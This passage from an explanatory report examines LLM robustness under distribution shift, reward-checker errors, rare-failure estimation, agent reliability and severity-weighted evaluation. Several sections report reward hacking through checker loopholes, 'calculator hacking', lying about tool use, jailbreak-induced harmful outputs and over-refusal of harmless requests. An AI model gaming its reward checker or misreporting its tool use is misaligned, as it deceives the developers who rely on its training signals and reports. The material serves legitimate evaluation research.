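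#### The replies

Lin and colleagues repeated the card game and saw a similar collapse, which they attribute to fixed prompts, as in Sokoban. Fixed prompts would also explain the navigation results, since a model that has only answered with compass points may keep using them when the prompt asks for "left" or "right".

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on answers without worked reasoning, using varied card values, raised its accuracy from 23% to 71% in a version where jacks, queens and kings all counted as 5. Accuracy stayed near 7% in a version where they counted as 11, 12 and 13, which are larger numbers than the model had trained on. When the training data also included worked reasoning, accuracy on that second version reached 89%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning.

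This is good evidence against the claim that supervised fine-tuning can only memorise, but it does not show that developers can do without reinforcement learning. The worked solutions came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The results also do not cover reinforcement learning with varied prompts, which might have closed the gap. In Sokoban, Llama solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles after reinforcement learning, so its low scores on the variants mostly reflect failed training.

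Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied a broader shift, from mathematics to other subjects. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem gave a lower average.

But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same number of correct attempts, about 39,000, fine-tuning performed almost as well as reinforcement learning. When they added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, it performed equally well, perhaps because many of those attempts contain sound intermediate steps. Fine-tuning on the best mixture, with 90% of solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, performed better than reinforcement learning.

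Hou and colleagues attribute this to rare techniques. They had a language model label the techniques in each solution and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. The trained model then used these more often to solve questions in other subjects.

Some of the measured differences may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after fine-tuning on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. Guessing would give about 10%, so the fine-tuned model probably failed to present its answers in a format that could be scored. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two averages. Scoring the format separately would show how much of the remaining gap is also due to formatting.

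*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference to the data, in models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the examples. Together, these replies suggest that much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the varied solutions it generates. The experiments cover new rules and new subjects, but provide little evidence about typing errors or irrelevant sentences. A cleaner comparison would combine each training method with both fixed and varied prompts, take the supervised solutions from a model that had not been trained on the task with reinforcement learning, and include reworded problems in the test.

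### Loopholes in the checker

Reinforcement learning can also teach a shortcut. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards:

*advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation*

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A checker might accept the right answer but also, by mistake, any multiple of 5. If one of eight answers is right, two are wrong multiples of 5, and five are wrong in other ways, the average reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about 1.3 and each rejected one about −0.8, so training reinforces three answers, two of which are wrong.

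Once the model always answers with a multiple of 5, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The checker's rewards then no longer train the model to solve the problem.

The loophole comes from the detection study by Zhang and colleagues. There, models that learned to read the answer from a problem's index number earned more reward than models trained without the loophole, but failed when the researchers removed the number or made it misleading.

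*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a less obvious loophole in tasks where a model has to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tests only whether the response labels those examples correctly, so a response could pass by listing the labels one by one, which would be useless for a new example. The paper also proves that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving the correct responses. The developer needs outside information, such as a second checker or a sample that people have marked.

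Checkers also reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Training with a checker that accepts "0.5" but not "1/2" teaches the model to prefer one answer format.

Reinforcement learning therefore does not protect a model against a shift that removes the loophole, however varied the model's solutions are. One possible safeguard is to reward an answer only if the model also solves a version of the problem with new numbers. This would catch a model that had memorised the answer, but not one that always exploits the same loophole in the checker.

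### Computation at answer time

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change how it arrives at an answer. The simplest option is to have the model reason more, but this helps only in some cases. Reasoning models did better than other models on altered puzzles, while reasoning did not make GPT-5.4 robust to typing errors. Chu and colleagues report that allowing more attempts at an answer improved generalisation to new rules. But their model received a checker's comments on its earlier attempts, and few users have a checker that implements the new rule.

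Repeated sampling has a model answer the same question several times and takes the most common answer. If a model solves a question in 60% of attempts and all its wrong attempts agree, the majority of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time. If it solves the question in only 40% of attempts, the majority is right about 15% of the time. Repeated sampling therefore corrects occasional errors but makes a model's usual errors more frequent.

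Another option is to have the model first rewrite the problem in a standard form, without typos or irrelevant details. This targets changes in wording, but it can't restore a number that a typo has destroyed. It can also remove a detail that matters, such as the fact that a jug already contains four litres, and turn an unusual puzzle back into the familiar version.

#### Running code

Translating a problem into a program is the strictest kind of rewriting. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested whether it makes answers more robust, using 1,000 pairs of GSM-Symbolic problems, each made up of an original and a version with new names and numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved each problem in three ways: by reasoning in words, by writing a single program, and by writing code one step at a time and seeing each result.

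| Method | Original | Modified | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Drop ± standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 | 1.3 ± 0.5 points |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 | 1.7 ± 0.7 points |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 | 1.4 ± 0.6 points |

(The standard errors follow from the numbers of changed answers and treat the pairs as independent.)

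Code did not improve robustness, but the study doesn't show that it did harm. Kutakh's test of the three methods gives *p* = 0.096, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it treats the methods as separate groups although they all answered the same problems. The pairs are not independent either, because GSM-Symbolic fills each template many times. One problem, about corn and cannoli, appears 11 times. Each code method failed 9 of its modified versions, while reasoning in words failed 2. Without that problem, about 22 answers would have turned wrong with one program, and about 16 each with code in steps and reasoning in words.

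The problem is ambiguous. Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". He ends up with 200 items if "the number of cannolis" means the 60 he has just bought, or 240 if it means the 100 he now has. A program has to adopt one reading, and either version will run without an error.

Another problem shows how a wrong formalisation leads to a confident wrong answer. Mike writes to three people, sends each of them two letters of five pages a week, and needs six minutes per page:

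*3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or 3 hours*

On all eight copies of the original problem, the step-by-step method answered 6 hours. It had apparently counted the letters Mike receives as well as those he writes, which doubles the total. The arithmetic is flawless for the wrong formula. The method tells the model to correct a step when its code returns an error message, but a valid program for the wrong problem produces none. (On the modified versions, the method was right five times out of eight, which makes its overall drop look smaller.)

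Older results fit this explanation. Kutakh cites a test with much larger numbers, on which accuracy fell by 14.3% when models wrote programs and by about 70% when they reasoned in words. On another benchmark, GSM-Plus, irrelevant information lowered accuracy by 41–44% for program-based methods and by 32–39% for reasoning in words. Code helps with harder arithmetic but doesn't keep a model from misreading the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely makes mistakes in grade-school arithmetic, so code can't improve its arithmetic much.

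Kutakh also required the single-program method to begin with code, and its example programs contained no comments. The study therefore tested code as a replacement for reasoning in words, whereas many current systems use both. A fairer test would let the model reason first and then decide whether to write a program, and would include irrelevant clauses and larger numbers. It could also have the model write two programs from separate readings of the question. If the programs gave different answers, the developer would have a warning that a single program cannot provide, although two programs based on the same misreading would still give the same answer.

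## Deciding which failures matter for deployment

Consistency training made Gemini 2.5 Flash resist more jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Whether a developer should accept this tradeoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy doesn't measure because it counts every error the same. Failures also differ in how often they occur, whether anyone notices them in time, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

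### Expected loss

A simple formula combines these differences into an average loss per use:

*expected loss = Σ fᵢ · [dᵢ · cᵢ + (1 − dᵢ) · hᵢ]*

For each kind of failure *i*, *f* is how often it occurs per use, *d* is the share that someone catches in time, *c* is the cost of correcting a caught failure, and *h* is the harm from an uncaught one. The size of *h* depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. A shop can refund a wrong charge, but a wrong dose may do permanent damage.

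Suppose a pharmacy is choosing between two models for translating medicine labels. A clumsy phrase causes 1 unit of harm because the patient has to ask what it means. A critical error, such as a missing "not", causes 2 units if the pharmacist catches it and 500 if not. The pharmacist catches half of these errors, so a critical error causes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 500 = 251 units of harm on average.

| Per 10,000 labels | Model A | Model B |
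|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 95% |
| Clumsy phrases | 280 | 498 |
| Critical errors | 20 | 2 |
| Expected loss | 280 + 20 × 251 = 5,300 | 498 + 2 × 251 = 1,000 |

Model A is more accurate, but its expected loss is more than five times as high. If the pharmacist caught 99% of critical errors, each would add only about 7 units of loss on average. The totals would then be about 420 for A and 512 for B, and A would be the better choice.

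The right model therefore depends on who uses it and how they check its output. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of failure, the rate of failures over time and their expected severity as separate things to assess. Model A, which fails on 3% of labels, makes one critical error a day in a pharmacy that prints 500 labels a day and one every ten days in a pharmacy that prints 50. The expected loss per label is the same in both if their pharmacists are equally careful.

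### Critical errors in translation

Machine translation was an early test of whether software could find the errors that matter most. Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, describe a competition to detect critical errors without a reference translation. They define these as misleading changes of meaning that may have consequences for health, safety, law, reputation, religion or money. The competition covered five categories:

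- toxic language that the translation adds, removes or changes
- health or safety risks
- wrong or missing names
- reversed sentiment or negation, including "possibly" translated as "with certainty"
- wrong numbers, dates, times or units

Three professional translators marked each sentence, and a sentence counted as having a critical error if at least two of them found one. The texts were comments by Wikipedia users, which contain many insults and names, so critical errors were more common than in many other texts.

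Each detector's score was its Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for a detector that provides no information. A detector that labels every sentence as harmless scores 0, even if its accuracy is high.

| Translation from English into | Sentences with a critical error | Best detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 28% | 0.55 |
| Czech | 17% | 0.51 |
| Chinese | 16% | 0.35 |
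| Japanese | 9% | 0.32 |

If a detector flags as many translations as contain critical errors, a score of 0.55 on 1,000 German translations means it finds about 189 of the 280 with critical errors and wrongly flags 91 others. Under the same assumption, a score of 0.32 on 1,000 Japanese translations means it finds about 34 of 90.

Specia and colleagues also report that the models detected errors with F1 scores of around 0.9 or higher. These scores are probably for the sentences *without* critical errors. For German, an F1 of 0.9 on the sentences with critical errors would normally come with a Matthews correlation of about 0.86, and no system came close to that. For Japanese, even a system that never flagged anything would have an F1 of about 0.95 on the sentences without critical errors.

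Later evidence is mixed. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) tested language models on 50 German translations that each contained a critical error. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B, both now old, found most of the errors but also flagged many correct passages and missed important information more than a quarter of the time. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a more recent study of farm machinery manuals, cites an adversarial test in which even a strong quality estimator missed antonyms and removed negations. It also cites rule-based checks that find wrong numbers and units with high precision.

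These results suggest using separate detectors for separate kinds of error. A program can compare the numbers in a source text with those in its translation, but checking negation requires a model that understands both sentences. *INVAR-Agri* trains a language model on errors deliberately inserted into operator manuals. This is an easy way to get examples of rare mistakes, but a detector might learn to recognise how the errors were inserted instead of the change in meaning. Testing the detector on real mistakes from translation systems would show whether this had happened.

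### What users send

To estimate how often each failure will occur, a developer has to know what people will ask. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept about 479,000 English prompts with their first replies. They then divided this data in three separate ways: by time into twelve successive periods, by user into eight groups based on how early people joined and how much they wrote, and by location into nine places, such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

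They then fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data from one period, group or location and tested them on another. In each test, GPT-4o judged whether the model or an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test setting, gave the better reply.

The researchers measured the shift itself with MAUVE, which represents each prompt as a vector, groups the vectors into clusters and compares how two sets of prompts are spread over them. A score near 1 means the sets are very similar, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

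| What differs | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the share of comparisons the model lost, not a fall in accuracy. A reply can lose to a slightly better one and still be good. In the comparison across time periods, the models and the oracle were fairly evenly matched, although the models lost more often as the gap between training and test periods grew. This comparison was also milder by design, because the oracle's training data included the earlier periods.

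The results for user groups are harder to explain. MAUVE measured the smallest prompt shift across user groups, yet the models lost about twice as often there as they did under shifts over time. A single measure of shift is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a model will lose.

Repeated prompts may explain part of the loss. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample and found that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. The oracle trained on other prompts from the same group, so it may have already seen nearly identical requests. Putting all of each user's prompts in either training or testing would remove this advantage. A second control would compare two oracles trained on separate samples from the same group, which should win about equally often.

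#### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can test a new one on real requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Sample recent conversations with the old model and remove everything after a chosen user message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search for new ones.
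4. Use each behaviour's rate as a forecast, then compare it with the rate after release.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, with personal identifiers removed. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about using a tool. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rate observed later. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

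For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", which OpenAI classes as a way of exploiting the reward used in training. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

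Williams and colleagues trace the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that respond differently, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5 times. The sample excludes business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so these figures provide little evidence about those uses.

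### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

Even a perfectly representative test can miss a rare failure. If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of what the tests leave plausible:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence. At 10 million uses a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. If the checker finds only two thirds of failures, the upper limit rises to about 0.15%, or 15,000 failures a day. These limits are no longer valid if users send different requests from those in the test.

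Measuring a very low failure rate precisely takes a very large number of tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate would take about 10 million tests.

#### Searching where failures concentrate

Kim, Gu and colleagues found a way to reduce this number for mathematics problems. They filled templates from GSM-Symbolic with new names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each, and took the majority answer from several attempts. The failures were very unevenly spread. For one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7.

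In another problem, Katy mixes teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in the ratio 15 to 1, using a total of 736 teaspoons and cups, so the correct answer is 690 teaspoons of sugar. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started converting cups into teaspoons and answered 360. In that template, 86% of its failures occurred when the water's part of the ratio was 1. This looks like a surface-level failure, since the phrase "1 cup" seems to trigger a conversion that the problem doesn't require.

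Their method learns which values cause failures, tests those values more often, and then corrects for having done so:

*estimated failure rate = average of (failure × normal probability of the input / probability used in the test)*

Suppose a risky value occurs in 5% of inputs, but the tester uses it in half of 2,000 tests. Each failure with that value then counts as 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 failures. If the tester finds ten such failures and no others, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.1 / 2,000 = 0.05%. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one failure in 2,000 tests, too few for a useful estimate.

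In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than ordinary sampling. It also distinguished models that look identical on a normal test. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. But the method relies on a list of the values that can vary, and nobody has such a list for everything users might type.

#### Rare answers to ordinary prompts

A model can answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4,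 the share rose from 1% to 27%.

To estimate such rates with fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweight the answers by how probable they are under the original model. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Researchers have also found that rewriting a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who precisely measures that probability for one wording may therefore still have a poor estimate of the risk in use.

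#### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behaviour, and study how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Štefánik planned to estimate a related measure for translation models, the probability of a critical error.

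The forecast relies on a regularity in the most dangerous prompts. If *Q(n)* is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then:

*log(−log Q(n)) ≈ A − B · log n*

The researchers fit the line to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extend it. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the method assumes that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase:

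| One prompt in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts that ask for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value; across all settings for this task, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

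An error of a factor of ten is large for a release decision, but a developer can still use such a forecast to distinguish one failure a year from hundreds a day. The method's main weakness is that it assumes test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers change their methods when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for the model. The experiments also extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained, while a popular model may receive a million times as many.

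*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extrapolation by searching in stages. The method keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme behaviour, generates similar ones, and repeats. If three stages each keep the top tenth and a fifth of the final prompts reach the limit, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.02%. The method needed as few as 200 replies and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their weights. However, it builds prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn that the results are not rates to expect in deployment. The results are more useful for comparing models under identical conditions.

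### Reliability over long tasks

A small error rate can cause frequent failure in an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser. If every step must succeed, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. To complete 80% of such tasks, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step.

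In practice, errors at different steps are rarely independent. An agent that failed at every step of one task in 100 and never failed on the others would still average 99% reliability per step, but it would complete 99% of its tasks. Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks.

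METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon is about 3 hours. If failures occurred at a constant rate over a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The shorter figure suggests that the model fails some fairly short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

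Neither figure shows what happens when the agent fails. An agent that stops and asks for help has failed the task, and so has one that deletes a customer's account. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release. A batch of 100 runs takes less than ten minutes, and the tests caught faulty tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read tool calls.

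In these simulations, any tool that would make a change returns an artificial response instead, so the tests do not cover delays, lasting changes or side effects in the bank's real systems. These failures may be the hardest to reverse. A developer could use a test copy of the systems, with invented customers and a record of every change, to count completed tasks and harmful actions separately.

### Choosing a response

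Fixing the model is most practical when failures are concentrated. If most of them involve one number or phrase, a developer can add training examples or send those questions to a separate program. The developer then has to test on new inputs, because removing one shortcut can strengthen others.

If a fix is not available, the model can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer, or hand the case to a person. With *q* for the probability of a critical error, *h* for its harm and *r* for the cost of declining or of human review, a simple rule is:

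*do not answer alone if q · h > r*

If an uncaught error costs 500 units and a review costs 5, the model should send the reviewer any case with an error probability above 1%. This assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes and that the model stays calibrated in the new setting, which the developer should check with labelled cases.

Reviewers also miss errors. Specia and colleagues warn that even a professional translator can overlook a critical error while editing a fluent translation. Review also helps little if the detector sends reviewers the wrong cases. In the German example, someone who read only the 280 flagged translations would not see 91 of those with critical errors.

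Restricting use works better when the risky cases are easy to recognise in advance. A developer could offer German translations without review but require review for Japanese medical texts, or let an agent read accounts but not close them. For irreversible actions, asking for approval beforehand is safer than relying on someone to notice a mistake afterwards.

The last option is to withhold the model. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results on deception and on whether the model stayed within its authorised scope. A high average score on useful tasks would not have resolved either concern. Withholding a model also deprives users of any benefits it would have had over the existing one, so the comparison should include the failures of the system they will keep using.

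### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.

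The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the EU AI Act had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because its errors can cause harm.

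Article 15 doesn't set a maximum failure rate or define how many minor errors equal a serious one. The word "appropriate" allows different limits for different uses, but it also means that a provider can't show compliance with a single accuracy score.

### Who sets the weights

The 500 units assigned to a missed critical error have no scientific basis. A pharmacy might base the number on the cost of a lawsuit, while a patient would base it on the injury. People also disagree about whether a mistranslated insult is worse than a missed appointment, and the 2021 competition gave both the same label. Critics can fairly say that an expected-loss score presents a value judgement as a measurement.

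Weighting failures by severity requires value judgements, but so does accuracy, which gives a clumsy phrase the same weight as a wrong dose. It is better to make the weights visible by publishing them with the unweighted number of failures of each kind, so that readers can substitute their own. Agreeing on the weights with patients, pharmacists and other affected people before anyone sees the results would make it harder to choose weights that favour a preferred model.

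Often the decision doesn't depend on an exact weight. Model A produces 218 fewer clumsy phrases than model B but 18 more critical errors, so A is the better choice only if a critical error is, on average, less than about 12 times as bad as a clumsy phrase. People who disagree about whether the right number is 50 or 5,000 would still choose B. If their estimates fell on both sides of 12, the developer would have to report the disagreement and explain the choice.

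Some people reject such trade-offs and hold that no number of smoother labels can compensate for a death. A developer can respect this view by setting a maximum rate for the gravest failures and comparing expected losses only among models that stay below it. The evaluation should also report results for the worst-served groups, such as patients who speak a less common language, alongside the total. Setting the maximum rate is still a value judgement, and for very rare failures the tests may be too small to show that any model meets it.
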